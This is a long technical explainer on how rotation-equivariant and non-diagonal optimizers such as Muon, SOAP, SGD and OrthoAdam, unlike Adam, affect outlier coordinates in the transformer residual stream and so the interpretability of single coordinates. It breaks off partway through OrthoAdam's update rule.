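# What Rotation-Equivariant and Non-Diagonal Optimizers Do to the Interpretability of Transformers

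## Residual coordinates, rotations and outliers

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, revises the list layer by layer, and uses the final version to compute a probability for every possible next token. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the model computes from those numbers and the network's weights. An obvious first question is whether a single number in the list, such as entry 417, stands for something or is an arbitrary mixture.

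In theory, the architecture gives no reason for any residual coordinate to be special. In practice, a few coordinates grow far larger than the rest when the model is trained with Adam, the usual optimizer (the rule that converts gradients into weight changes). These large coordinates can shrink or disappear with optimizers that do not work coordinate by coordinate, such as plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), OrthoAdam, SOAP or Muon, and with some small changes to the architecture.

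### The residual stream and its rotations

The residual stream is a vector of d numbers for each token, with d in the hundreds for small models and in the tens of thousands for the largest. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's embedding (its starting vector) and everything the layers have added so far. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers work on each token alone. Both kinds read from the stream by multiplying it by a full matrix, and write to it by multiplying their result by another full matrix and adding the product back. No read or write matrix handles a single residual coordinate (one of the d entries) by itself, and every number a layer takes in is a weighted sum of all d.

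This has a consequence that a few lines of algebra make exact. Take a layer with one read matrix R, one write matrix W and any function σ in between, so that the layer maps the stream x to

x + W σ(Rx).

Now choose an orthogonal matrix Q, one with QᵀQ = I. Multiplying by Q is a rotation (mirror images count too): it changes the coordinates of a vector and keeps all lengths and angles. Rotate the stream to Qx and counter-rotate the weights, replacing R by RQᵀ and W by QW. The function σ receives RQᵀQx = Rx, exactly what it received before, and the new output is

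Qx + QW σ(Rx) = Q(x + W σ(Rx)),

which is the old output, rotated. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, give the proof in this form and point out that σ itself need not be compatible with rotation, because Qᵀ cancels Q before σ acts.

The next layer can undo the rotation in the same way, as can every later layer and the unembedding, the matrix that turns the last vector into scores for the next token. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, list the matrices that must rotate together: the token, position and unembedding matrices, plus six matrices per layer pair (query, key, value and output in attention, up and down in the MLP). They must all use the same Q, because a layer's output can only be added to the residual stream if both are in the same coordinates. Every trained transformer of this kind therefore has infinitely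 many rotated versions that give the same probabilities for every text but differ in every coordinate. This means that the function the network computes cannot be what makes entry 417 special.

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture encourages features to line up with the coordinate axes. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) instead defines a privileged basis as a set of coordinate directions whose statistics differ systematically from the rest. Under this definition, training can create a privileged basis even when the architecture does not. Measurements of activations can test only for this statistical kind.

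An MLP neuron is a hidden unit inside an MLP layer. The layer applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit individually, so rotating the hidden vector would change what the layer computes. Residual coordinates have no such individual nonlinearity, so a rotation can mix them without changing what the model computes, if the weights are adjusted to match. Researchers do not always keep the two terms distinct. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) calls residual coordinates "neurons", and "channel" and "feature dimension" are also common names for them.

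### What normalization does to the argument

Real transformers normalize the stream before each read, which can make the argument inexact. The simplest method, RMSNorm without learned parameters, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size. A rotation keeps that size, so the argument still holds. (Without normalization, it would hold for any invertible matrix, not only for rotations.) LayerNorm, an older method, first subtracts the average of the d entries from each of them. This deletes the vector's component along the fixed direction (1, 1, …, 1), and a rotation moves that direction, so the argument is no longer exact. The direction has an equal share in every coordinate, so it is about as far from the coordinate axes as a direction can be.

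Norm gains are more directly tied to the axes. After normalizing, RMSNorm and LayerNorm usually multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain. This is multiplication by a diagonal matrix D, and for a rotation Q, DQx generally differs from QDx. A single gain shared by all coordinates avoids this problem.

*SliceGPT* (2024), a compression method that deletes directions of the residual stream, first absorbs the linear parts of a trained model's LayerNorm, including the per-coordinate gains, into the neighbouring weight matrices. This leaves a plain RMSNorm network whose residual stream can be rotated without changing the output, provided the weights are rotated to match. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) nevertheless counts per-coordinate gains among the objects that privilege a basis. The two positions are compatible because *SliceGPT* absorbs the gains only after training. During training,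 they are separate parameters, each attached to one coordinate, and can scale that coordinate differently from its neighbours.

Gong and colleagues tested how much LayerNorm breaks the rotational symmetry. They rotated the weights of a small, randomly initialized transformer with about 1 million parameters and recorded the largest resulting change in its next-token distribution. The change was essentially zero with RMSNorm and very small with LayerNorm. Giving each matrix its own unrelated rotation changed the distribution much more. Because gains normally start at 1, a test on an untrained network measures the effect of mean subtraction but not of trained gains.

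In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) trained a 200-million-parameter transformer using a norm with no mean subtraction and one shared gain, then rotated all its weights at random. The test loss, about 3.02 nats, changed by far less than it does between two training runs with different random seeds. The trained network therefore did not depend on the axes it was trained on, even with floating-point rounding errors.

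### Outlier coordinates

In trained transformers, large features are far from evenly spread over the residual coordinates. If the axes were arbitrary, these features would spread over all the coordinates. A feature of length a that points in a random direction contributes about a/√d to each coordinate, which for d = 1,280 is less than 3% of its length.

Researchers were reporting oversized coordinates by 2021, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites work from 2021 in which deleting them clearly hurt performance on downstream tasks. They became widely known in 2022 through Tim Dettmers and colleagues, who wanted to run large models in 8-bit arithmetic. Rounding numbers to a few bits requires a common scale, and one very large entry takes up most of it. *LLM.int8()* (2022) counts a coordinate as an outlier if its magnitude is at least 6 in at least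 25% of the layers and at 6% or more of the token positions. Beyond a certain model size, such outliers appeared in all layers and at about 75% of positions, and 8-bit methods began to fail at the same size. The increase looks sudden when plotted against the number of parameters but gradual when plotted against perplexity (the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better).

The largest of these values were up to 20 times the size of any other coordinate. Smaller models have outliers too. Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model exceeded 6 at least once in a batch of about 131,000 tokens. This is a looser criterion than Dettmers's.

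An outlier coordinate can matter a great deal to the model and still carry little information about the text. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) reports two interventions that show this in models with 1.3 billion parameters. With ordinary softmax attention, deleting the dominant coordinate from the input of the attention layers raised perplexity from 15.66 to 448.70, while replacing it with its average over tokens raised perplexity only to 16.89. Nearly all of the damage from deletion therefore came from losing a constant offset rather than the coordinate's variation from token to token.

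### Massive activations and attention sinks

Massive activations are easy to confuse with outlier coordinates. An outlier coordinate is large on most tokens, whereas a massive activation is an extreme value at one coordinate on a few particular tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as one with a magnitude above 100 and roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, Meta's open model with 7 billion parameters, the largest value was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. Massive activations occurred only at coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and the first full stop or line break. Using a version of Dettmers's criteria, the researchers also found 10 outlier coordinates in this model and 25 in the 13-billion-parameter model, none of which had massive activations.

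The two phenomena are less clearly separated in GPT2-Medium. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that the same coordinates stand out at every position, with the most extreme values on the first token. A measurement that pools all tokens can therefore mix the two phenomena, and partly for this reason they report the first token separately.

Massive activations resemble the dominant coordinate of the 2026 experiment in that both behave like constants. Setting four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B broke the model, but setting them to their average values left its perplexity on WikiText, a standard test corpus, at 5.47.

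An attention sink is a token, very often the first one, that draws a disproportionate share of attention regardless of its meaning. Sinks are a property of attention weights, not of the residual stream, but they tend to occur on the same tokens as massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, showed that this link is largely a side effect of where transformers place their normalization. They could suppress either phenomenon separately without making the model worse at predicting text. Outlier coordinates are also separable from sinks. When Kaul and colleagues changed softmax so that an attention head could attend to nothing, the dominance of the first token almost vanished, but the outliers on later tokens stayed.

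### Measuring alignment with kurtosis

A threshold such as 6 is arbitrary, and most later work uses kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For one token's vector with entries x₁ to x_d and average μ, it is

kurtosis = mean of (xⱼ − μ)⁴ ÷ [mean of (xⱼ − μ)²]².

Fourth powers let a few large entries dominate the numerator. A Gaussian distribution gives 3.

Kaul and colleagues analyse a simple model of a residual vector, a single outlier plus Gaussian noise. Suppose d = 1,000, with one coordinate at 30 and the other 999 drawn from a standard Gaussian. The squares add up to about 900 + 1,000, so their mean is 1.9. The fourth powers add up to about 810,000 + 3,000, so their mean is 813. Ignoring μ, which is tiny, the kurtosis is 813 ÷ 1.9², or about 225. A random rotation keeps the vector's length of about 44 but spreads the outlier over all thousand coordinates, with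 a magnitude of roughly one in each. The entries then look like draws from a Gaussian with variance 1.9, the largest is around 5, and the kurtosis is about 3.

For any vector of dimension d, the expected kurtosis after a uniformly random rotation is 3d/(d + 2) without centring, or 2.994 for d = 1,000. A single token's kurtosis can differ from this by a few tenths, so researchers average over many tokens. An average well above 3 means that the vectors are not randomly oriented relative to the axes, so the basis is privileged in the statistical sense. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues found kurtosis far above 3 in the native coordinates of their own model, and almost exactly 3 after a fixed random rotation of the same activations. Comparing scores before and after a random rotation is a useful test for other quantities as well.

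A kurtosis of 3 does not show that individual coordinates are meaningless. If each coordinate carried one meaningful feature, and the features happened to have Gaussian values of equal variance, kurtosis would be 3 even though every coordinate was interpretable. Elhage and colleagues mention this possibility but think it unlikely, on the intuition that many features are sparse, meaning absent from most tokens. Because this is only an intuition, an experiment that reports a drop to 3 shows that extreme values have become smaller, but not that the coordinates have lost their meaning.

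Papers define kurtosis in at least three ways, so comparing their numbers takes some care. Elhage et al. and Kaul et al. compute it per token, across coordinates, as above. Other papers subtract 3 and report excess kurtosis. He et al. first take the root-mean-square size of each coordinate over many tokens, then compute the kurtosis of those d sizes without centring. The result is 1 when all coordinates are equally large and d when a single one dominates. The table applies each version to the worked example, assuming that the outlier is 30 on every token.

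| Version | Value with no outliers | Example, native coordinates | Example, after random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per token, across coordinates | 3 | about 225 | about 3 |
| Excess kurtosis | 0 | about 222 | about 0 |
| Of each coordinate's root-mean-square size | 1 | about 225 | about 1.4 |

The last entry stays above 1 because a constant offset is still larger in some coordinates than in others after rotation. A reported value of 3 therefore means no visible alignment in the per-token version, but clear differences in size between coordinates in the version of He and colleagues. The per-token value cannot exceed the model width d and approaches it when one coordinate is much larger than the rest, so a kurtosis of 500 is near the maximum for a model of width 512 but far below it for a model of width 4,096.

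### Reading a model without its axes

Researchers also study the residual stream with methods that use the whole activation vector rather than single coordinates. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a property from that vector, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions can point anywhere. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found that a dictionary from one training run of the small model Pythia-70m failed on the activations of another run until a rotation aligned the two runs.

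Training aligns large activations with single coordinates, and Adam is the main suspected cause. The finished network can work without this alignment. If a different optimizer removes it, what does a person trying to understand the model lose?

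## Theory: which optimizers can single out a coordinate

If the network's function does not depend on the coordinate axes, only the starting weights or the training process can make some axes special. An optimizer can do this only if its steps depend on the axes, that is, if it is not rotation-equivariant. An optimizer is rotation-equivariant if rotating the starting weights rotates the whole training run and changes nothing else.

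Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, define this for the vector w of all the network's weights. For a rotation Q, they consider the rotated loss f_Q(w) = f(Qᵀw), which has the same value at Qw as the original loss f has at w. If an equivariant optimizer steps from w to w′ on f, it steps from Qw to Qw′ on f_Q. Gradient descent has this property because the gradient of f_Q at Qw is Q∇f(w). With learning rate η, the step from Qw therefore ends at

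Qw − ηQ∇f(w) = Q(w − η∇f(w)).

An example with two weights shows that Adam is not rotation-equivariant. Suppose the gradient is (3, 1). Adam's first step is essentially a sign step, which keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so it goes along (1, 1). (We leave out the minus sign on each step because it doesn't affect the comparison.) If we rotate the problem by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83), and the sign step is again (1, 1). Rotating that step back gives (1.41, 0), which is 45 degrees away from the original step, so the direction Adam takes depends on the choice of coordinates.

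Gradient descent steps along (3, 1) whether we compute the step in the original axes or compute it in rotated axes and rotate it back. So does Muon, which treats the gradient as a matrix and sets its singular values to one. A one-row matrix has only one singular value, its length, so Muon's step is (3, 1)/√10, or about (0.95, 0.32).

### The update rules

Take one weight matrix Θ, with gradient G at the current step. Gradient descent replaces Θ by Θ − ηG. Most optimizers use momentum, a running average of past gradients:

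M ← βM + (1 − β)G.

If every gradient rotates, their average rotates with them, so momentum does not affect equivariance.

Adam keeps a second running average, S, of the squared gradient entries:

S ← β₂S + (1 − β₂)(G ⊙ G), Θ ← Θ − η M̂ / (√Ŝ + ε).

Here the multiplication ⊙, the square root and the division all act entry by entry, and the hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. On the first step, M̂ equals G and √Ŝ equals |G|, so every entry of the step is close to +1 or −1. Squaring breaks the symmetry because rotating a matrix and then squaring its entries gives a different result from squaring them first and then rotating.

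Muon has no such entrywise operation. It takes the singular value decomposition of the momentum, M = UΣVᵀ, which splits a matrix into pairs of directions (the columns of U and V) with a strength for each pair (the singular values in Σ). Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, write the idealized rule as

Θ ← Θ − ηUVᵀ,

so that every direction present in the momentum gets the same strength. Computing the decomposition at every step would be slow. Muon instead divides M by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) to get X, then repeats the Newton–Schulz iteration, usually five times:

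X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X.

This leaves the singular vectors unchanged and turns each singular value s into as + bs³ + cs⁵. With the usual coefficients (3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315), a singular value of 0.1 becomes about 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and 0.71 in successive rounds. The result is only roughly orthogonal, but the equivariance is exact, because if X becomes XQ, XXᵀ stays the same and each term gains a factor of Q on the right.

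Shampoo, an older method, accumulates two matrices over all steps so far, B = ΣGGᵀ and C = ΣGᵀG, and uses the update

Θ ← Θ − η (B + λI)^(−1/4) G (C + λI)^(−1/4),

where λ is a small damping constant. On the first step without damping, each singular value σ becomes σ^(−1/2) · σ · σ^(−1/2) = 1, which is Muon's update without momentum. Under a rotation, B and C rotate too, and the whole update follows.

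SOAP (Vyas et al., 2024) runs Adam in Shampoo's eigenvector basis. It keeps running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG, whose eigenvectors form the matrices E and F. It then computes G′ = EᵀGF, applies Adam's rule to G′ to get a step N′, and transforms back to EN′Fᵀ. Adam still works entry by entry, but along axes that come from the gradients. Rotating the problem rotates E and F with it and leaves G′ unchanged, apart from the order and signs of the eigenvectors, which make no difference to Adam. SOAP is therefore equivariant as long as the eigenvalues are distinct. OrthoAdam uses a fixed random basis instead, so it still has special directions, but they are not the residual coordinates.

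Experiments by Maes and colleagues suggest that Adam's training speed depends on the basis it works in, and that the native basis is not necessarily the best. Randomly rotating the space of all weights in which Adam computes its steps slowed training by 16% for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and by 96% for a small vision transformer. GPT-2 trained faster than in the native axes when Adam used the singular vectors of each layer's gradient as axes, updated every 200 steps. Rotating only among the weights that feed the same output unit did not slow training. In a matrix that reads from the residual stream, those weights correspond one to one to the residual coordinates, so Adam seems to gain little speed there from working in the residual axes.

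### Singh's classification

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, studies models that use two weight matrices A and B only through their product ABᵀ. Multiplying both on the right by an orthogonal matrix Q leaves the product unchanged, because QQᵀ = I. Singh calls this freedom a gauge. Suppose one run starts from (A, B) and another from (AQ, BQ), with the optimizer's internal state transformed to match. The optimizer is gauge-equivariant if, at every step, the second run's weights equal the first run's weights multiplied by Q. The product ABᵀ is then always the same in both runs.

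For memoryless rules, which use only the current gradient G, Singh adapts an earlier theorem by Villar and colleagues to give a complete answer. A rule Φ satisfies Φ(GQ) = Φ(G)Q for every rotation Q exactly when it has the form

Φ(G) = H(GGᵀ)G,

where H is some matrix computed from GGᵀ alone. The entries of GGᵀ are the inner products between the rows of G, and rotating all the rows together does not change them. Any rule of this form is therefore equivariant. In the other direction, two gradients of the same shape with the same GGᵀ differ only by a rotation, so an equivariant rule has to multiply both by the same H.

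Gradient descent has H = ηI, and Muon without momentum has H = η(GGᵀ)^(−1/2). In the two-weight example, GGᵀ is the number 10 and H is also a number, so every memoryless equivariant step must be a multiple of (3, 1), which the sign step (1, 1) is not. Singh also proves that applying a fixed nonlinear function to each entry separately is not equivariant, so the first steps of Adam, RMSProp, signSGD and Lion are not equivariant either.

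A quicker test applies to optimizers that follow steepest descent under some norm, choosing the step of a given size that lowers the loss fastest. If rotating a matrix from the right never changes its norm, the optimizer is equivariant. Gradient descent corresponds to the Frobenius norm and Muon to the spectral norm (the largest singular value), and rotation changes neither norm. Adam in its idealized sign form corresponds to the largest absolute entry, which falls from 3 to 2.83 in the example. Passing the test is sufficient for equivariance but not necessary, because some equivariant rules do not come from any norm.

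Singh then compared nine optimizers on matrix sensing, where the task is to reconstruct a hidden matrix from linear measurements. The hidden matrix was 40 × 40 with rank 3. The 462 measurements were too few to fix all 1,600 entries, so infinitely many matrices fitted the data, and the optimizer determined which one training found. The error is the distance from the hidden matrix relative to its size, averaged over three random seeds.

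| Optimizer | Gauge-equivariant | Recovery error |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | yes | 0.000 |
| Gradient descent | yes | 0.131 |
| Adam with one shared step size | yes | 0.201 |
| Shampoo | yes | 0.286 |
| Lion | no | 0.425 |
| Signum (sign of the momentum) | no | 0.445 |
| RMSProp | no | 0.527 |
| Adafactor | no | 0.543 |
| Adam | no | 0.573 |

The groups do not overlap, but equivariance explains only part of the difference. On larger matrices, Shampoo with fixed damping did worse than Adam at four of five sizes, and signum recovered the hidden matrix almost perfectly when its learning rate decayed over a longer run. A version of Adam with one step size per row, which is equivariant here but still adaptive, closed only about 30% of the gap between Adam and the version with one shared step size. Singh attributes the rest of the gap to unequal step sizes, which still differ between rows in the per-row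 version.

A more direct test keeps the optimizer fixed and changes only the basis. Across twelve sensing problems, randomly rotating the starting factors changed the matrix that Adam found by about a third of its size. Reordering the coordinates and flipping some of their signs moved the starting weights just as far, but changed the result only by rounding error. Gradient descent gave the same matrix in every case. The rotations did not consistently raise or lower Adam's recovery error.

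### From attention heads to the residual stream

The same symmetry exists inside each attention head. Attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through the product W_QᵀW_K, so multiplying both matrices on the left by the same orthogonal matrix leaves the scores unchanged. Singh trained pairs of small transformers, called "twins", on addition modulo 47. The twins in each pair started with the same function but different rotations inside their heads, and they saw the same data in the same order. Singh also trained a control pair whose weights initially differed only by random noise of size 10⁻⁷, to show how far rounding errors alone can make two runs diverge.

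After one step of Adam, the outputs of the rotated twins differed by about 0.4%, roughly 10,000 times the difference in the control pair. By the end of training, their query-key products differed by 56%, although their accuracies were nearly the same. With SGD and shared-step Adam, the twins differed only by rounding error. Muon's twins diverged late in training, but its control pair diverged just as much, so the cause was numerical instability rather than a failure of equivariance.

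This rotation acts on the space inside one head, not on the residual stream, so the 56% does not measure how strongly the stream is aligned with its axes. A rotation of the stream involves every matrix attached to it, rather than the two involved in the head symmetry, but the algebra for each matrix is the same. When the stream rotates, a read matrix and its gradient both gain a factor Qᵀ on the right, and a write matrix and its gradient both gain a factor Q on the left. Singh's condition therefore carries over to the residual stream if each matrix's update is equivariant on the side that connects to the stream.

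The scope of the symmetry also matters for Muon. In Singh's Muon runs, Adam trained the embeddings and the output matrix. This could not break the symmetry inside the heads, because neither matrix acts on the query-key space. But both act on the residual stream, so the same setup can pass the test for heads and fail it for residual coordinates.

*Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (Lau and Su, 2026) identifies the symmetry of each type of weight matrix. Query and key matrices can be rotated on both sides, so the optimizer's map Φ from gradient G to update should satisfy Φ(PGQᵀ) = PΦ(G)Qᵀ for all rotations P and Q, as Muon's does. In an MLP matrix, only the residual-stream side can be rotated. The nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately, so hidden units can only be permuted, and the argument that follows does not apply to MLP neurons.

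### The prediction for a single coordinate

Three assumptions together give a strong result about residual coordinates. First, the architecture is rotation-invariant, so rotating the stream and all the weights attached to it leaves the loss unchanged. Second, the initialization is isotropic, so rotated starting weights are as probable as the originals. Third, every update is equivariant.

Write θ for the starting weights, Q·θ for their rotated version, and T(θ) for the trained model, with the order of the training data fixed. Equivariant updates on a rotation-invariant loss give

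T(Q·θ) = Q·T(θ).

Because Q·θ has the same distribution as θ, T(Q·θ) has the same distribution as T(θ). Since T(Q·θ) = Q·T(θ), Q·T(θ) has that distribution too. A trained model and its rotated version are therefore equally likely over random initializations.

Now take any score s(model, u) of a direction u in the residual stream that does not change when the model and the direction rotate together. It could be the average size of the activations along u, their correlation with the past tense, or a person's rating of whether the texts with the largest activations have something in common. Let e be the axis of entry 417. Then s(T(θ), e) has the same distribution as

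s(Q·T(θ), e) = s(T(θ), Qᵀe).

This holds for every Q, so we can draw Q at random, which makes Qᵀe a random direction. The score of entry 417 therefore has the same distribution as the score of a random direction. This applies to any interpretability score that does not itself favour the coordinate axes.

Equivariant training can still produce a few dominant directions in the stream, but those directions should have no tendency to lie along the axes. With d = 1,000, the probability that some coordinate holds more than half of the squared length of a randomly oriented direction is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰. A strong outlier coordinate in even one trained model would therefore be evidence that one of the assumptions had failed. Single coordinates may still be meaningful, because the argument does not establish how much meaning a random direction carries.

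An optimizer that is not equivariant makes alignment possible but does not guarantee it. Adam's first step even points away from outliers, since a vector with equal numbers of +1 and −1 entries has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible. Theory alone therefore does not explain why Adam would make a few coordinates large. However, reordering coordinates or flipping their signs makes no difference to Adam, so if the network and its initialization also have this symmetry, every coordinate is equally likely to become an outlier. Which ones do would depend on the random initialization.

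### Starting weights, gains and embeddings

Isotropic initialization is the easiest of the three assumptions to satisfy. Independent Gaussian weights with equal variance are isotropic, and starting biases at zero and gains at one doesn't break the symmetry. PyTorch's standard linear layer draws its weights uniformly from a cube, which is not exactly isotropic, but the difference is small for sums over hundreds of weights.

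Per-coordinate norm gains break the architecture's assumed rotational symmetry once they differ from each other. They all start at one, so the symmetry holds at first. A single training step can break it, even with plain gradient descent, because each gain's gradient depends on the activations of its own coordinate. Muon is designed for matrices, so in most Muon runs Adam updates the gains. A layer of width 2,048 has only about 4,000 gains, compared with some 50 million other weights, but everything the layer reads from the residual stream passes through them. Outlier-Safe Pre-Training uses a single shared gain instead, which Adam can train without breaking the symmetry because its gradient is the same in every basis.

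Embeddings are a larger exception. *NorMuon* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Muon is typically used only for the matrices in hidden layers, while Adam or a similar optimizer updates the embeddings, the unembedding matrix, biases and scalars. An embedding matrix has one row per token and one column per residual coordinate. Adam gives each entry its own step size, so it acts directly on the coordinates of the first vector in the residual stream. The equivariant updates in later layers do not create further alignment with these coordinates by themselves, but they adapt to any alignment the embeddings introduce. A model described as "trained with Muon" therefore usually does not meet the conditions of the symmetry argument.

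Lau and Su think Adam is preferred here partly for computational reasons. Embedding matrices have far more rows than columns, which makes them hard to orthogonalize accurately with a simple Newton–Schulz iteration. One alternative is to rescale each token's gradient row according to the row's length. Rotating the residual stream does not change that length, so the update is equivariant, and each token still gets its own step size. Lau and Su replaced AdamW (Adam with a separate weight-decay term) on the matrices indexed by vocabulary, using either row-based updates of this kind or hybrids with a Muon-like step. This lowered the final validation loss in all four families of language models that they trained, though the gain was modest in the smallest dense model, a design similar to Qwen3-0.6B. Good training therefore does not require Adam's coordinate dependence in the embeddings.

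### Muon variants with extra scaling

Several newer optimizers add some of Adam's adaptive scaling back to Muon. Whether this affects residual coordinates depends on whether the scaling acts on a matrix's rows or its columns. Here, each row of a weight matrix corresponds to one output and each column to one input. Residual coordinates therefore correspond to the columns of matrices that read from the residual stream and the rows of matrices that write to it.

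After Muon's Newton–Schulz iteration, NorMuon divides each row of the update by a running root-mean-square of its entries. Li and colleagues added this step because they noticed that Muon's updates to an MLP layer had well-balanced singular values but rows of very different lengths. A final rescaling fixes the size of the whole update, so, as *The Row Normalization Puzzle in Muon* (2026) notes, only the relative sizes of the rows change. In a model with 1.1 billion parameters, NorMuon needed about 22% fewer steps than Adam to reach the same loss, while plain Muon needed about 10% fewer.

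In read matrices, each row corresponds to an MLP neuron or to a query, key or value dimension of an attention head. Scaling the rows multiplies the update by a diagonal matrix on the left, while rotating the residual stream multiplies it by a matrix on the right, so the two operations do not interfere. In write matrices, each row corresponds to a residual coordinate, so scaling the rows breaks the rotational symmetry.

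With exact orthogonalization, this would rarely matter. Li and colleagues point out that exactly orthogonalizing a full-rank matrix with no more rows than columns gives every row a length of 1, so NorMuon has nothing to correct. The matrices that write to the stream usually have this shape, since typically the attention output matrix is square and the MLP's down matrix is about four times as wide as it is tall. But five rounds of Newton–Schulz only approximate orthogonalization. A singular value that starts at 0.0001 reaches only about 0.05, so a row made up mainly of such weak directions stays short until NorMuon lengthens it.

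An ablation suggests that NorMuon's scaling of residual coordinates is large enough to affect the loss. In their 1.1-billion-parameter runs, Li and colleagues orthogonalized the query, key and value matrices together as one tall matrix. Given the layer sizes they state, only the matrices that write to the residual stream had no more rows than columns. Training went worse when they switched off row scaling for matrices of this shape. The scaling may not produce outliers, however, since evening out the updates could also work against them.

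AdaMuon goes further by dividing each entry of the orthogonalized update by its own running root-mean-square, as Adam does with the gradient (*AdaMuon*, 2025). This scaling acts on residual coordinates in both read and write matrices. Li and colleagues tested a similar optimizer, which applies Adam's scaling after Muon's orthogonalization, and found that it outperformed plain Muon but not NorMuon.

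*Optimizing Large Language Models with Chained LMOs* (2026) lists further variants and sorts them by whether they rescale before or after orthogonalization. For the residual stream, this order matters less than whether the scaling is per row, per column or per entry. *Adam Improves Muon* (2026) introduces NAMO, which adapts a single number for the whole matrix, so its scaling doesn't single out a coordinate. A variant, NAMO-D, uses a separate step size for each neuron. If "neuron" means an output unit, NAMO-D affects residual coordinates in the same matrices as NorMuon.

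| Optimizer | Added scaling | Acts on residual coordinates in read matrices | Acts on residual coordinates in write matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | none | no | no |
| NAMO | one number per matrix | no | no |
| NorMuon | per row | no | yes |
| Muon+, MuonEq | per row, per column or both | if per column | if per row |
| AdaMuon, Muon² | per entry | yes | yes |

An optimizer can adapt step sizes for individual MLP neurons without singling out coordinates of the residual stream. Lau and Su scale the rows of the matrices that read from the stream into the MLP, as NorMuon does, but scale the columns of the down matrix instead of its rows. Each scaled row or column then corresponds to one MLP neuron, and the update stays equivariant under rotations of the residual stream.

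## Training experiments that change the optimizer

The symmetry argument shows that Adam can single out residual coordinates, but whether it does has to be tested with training runs that change one part of the setup at a time. The main runs date from 2023 and 2024. None of them used Muon, and the largest model trained with a changed optimizer had 1.4 billion parameters.

### Ruling out normalization and rounding

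Elhage and colleagues first examined the parts of a transformer that depend on the axes. LayerNorm seemed the most likely cause of the outliers, so they trained a 200-million-parameter model with an axis-independent norm instead. It performed as well as a LayerNorm version, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed, so the axis dependence of LayerNorm could not explain the outliers.

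The next possible cause was floating-point rounding. Adding a small number to a large one discards some of the small number's digits, so a network might perform better if large and small features are in separate coordinates. Rotating a trained model had already shown that its forward pass did not depend on the original axes, but rounding could still affect training, when gradients can differ by many orders of magnitude.

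To test this, the researchers trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. In the shared-rotation model, every layer multiplied what it read from the stream by the same random matrix Q, and what it wrote by Qᵀ. In the independent-rotations model, every read and every write had its own random matrix. Neither change limits what the network can compute.

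Both models matched the ordinary model's loss, apart from slight differences during the first billion tokens. Kurtosis in the stream itself was almost exactly 3 in both. However, the rotated vectors that entered the MLP layers had tails about as heavy as the ordinary model's in the shared-rotation model, and only slightly heavy tails, mostly in early layers, in the independent-rotations model.

A little algebra explains the shared-rotation result. Write y = Qx for the rotated stream. A layer with read matrix R and write matrix W now computes

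x + QᵀW σ(RQx),

and multiplying by Q gives

y + W σ(Ry).

In terms of y, this is an ordinary transformer. If the embeddings go through the same rotation, it would train identically to the ordinary model in exact arithmetic. The only difference is that the computer adds up the stream in the coordinates of x. The outliers appeared in y, the coordinates that the weight matrices use. If rounding in these additions had caused them, they should have appeared in x.

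The independent-rotations model is a different training problem because each layer has its own axes. It has almost no outliers, which suggests that one layer cannot create much alignment alone, and that large outliers build up when many layers contribute to the same coordinate.

The cause must therefore depend on the coordinates in which the network stores its weights. Adam's updates do, because Adam gives each stored weight its own step size. But Elhage and colleagues arrived at Adam by elimination. They didn't train any models with another optimizer, and they did not rule out a contribution from an unidentified mechanism.

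### Replacing Adam with SGD

The direct test is to change the optimizer and keep everything else the same. *S2D* (2026), a paper on making models easier to compress, cites a 2024 comparison that did this with a 12-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about 0 throughout training with SGD plus momentum. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps as Adam to reach the same loss, which was practical only because the model was so small.

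This makes Adam the likely cause, but besides treating the axes differently, SGD has no adaptive step sizes and needed a much longer run. He and colleagues removed the difference in training length by training a six-layer residual MLP to classify small images, a task that both optimizers learn at similar speeds. Adam again produced higher kurtosis than SGD, with or without normalization layers. The values peaked at only about 40 in individual layers, far below those in language models. The outliers appeared only after the researchers whitened the input images, which removes correlations between pixels, so the data seem to matter too.

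### OrthoAdam

Kaul and colleagues designed OrthoAdam to keep Adam's adaptive step sizes but change the axes. For each weight tensor, written as a vector θ, it draws a random orthogonal matrix Q once, before training. Each training step then has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient g as usual and rotate it: ḡ = Qg.
2. Update Adam's two running averages with the rotated gradient: m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)ḡ and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)(ḡ ⊙ ḡ).
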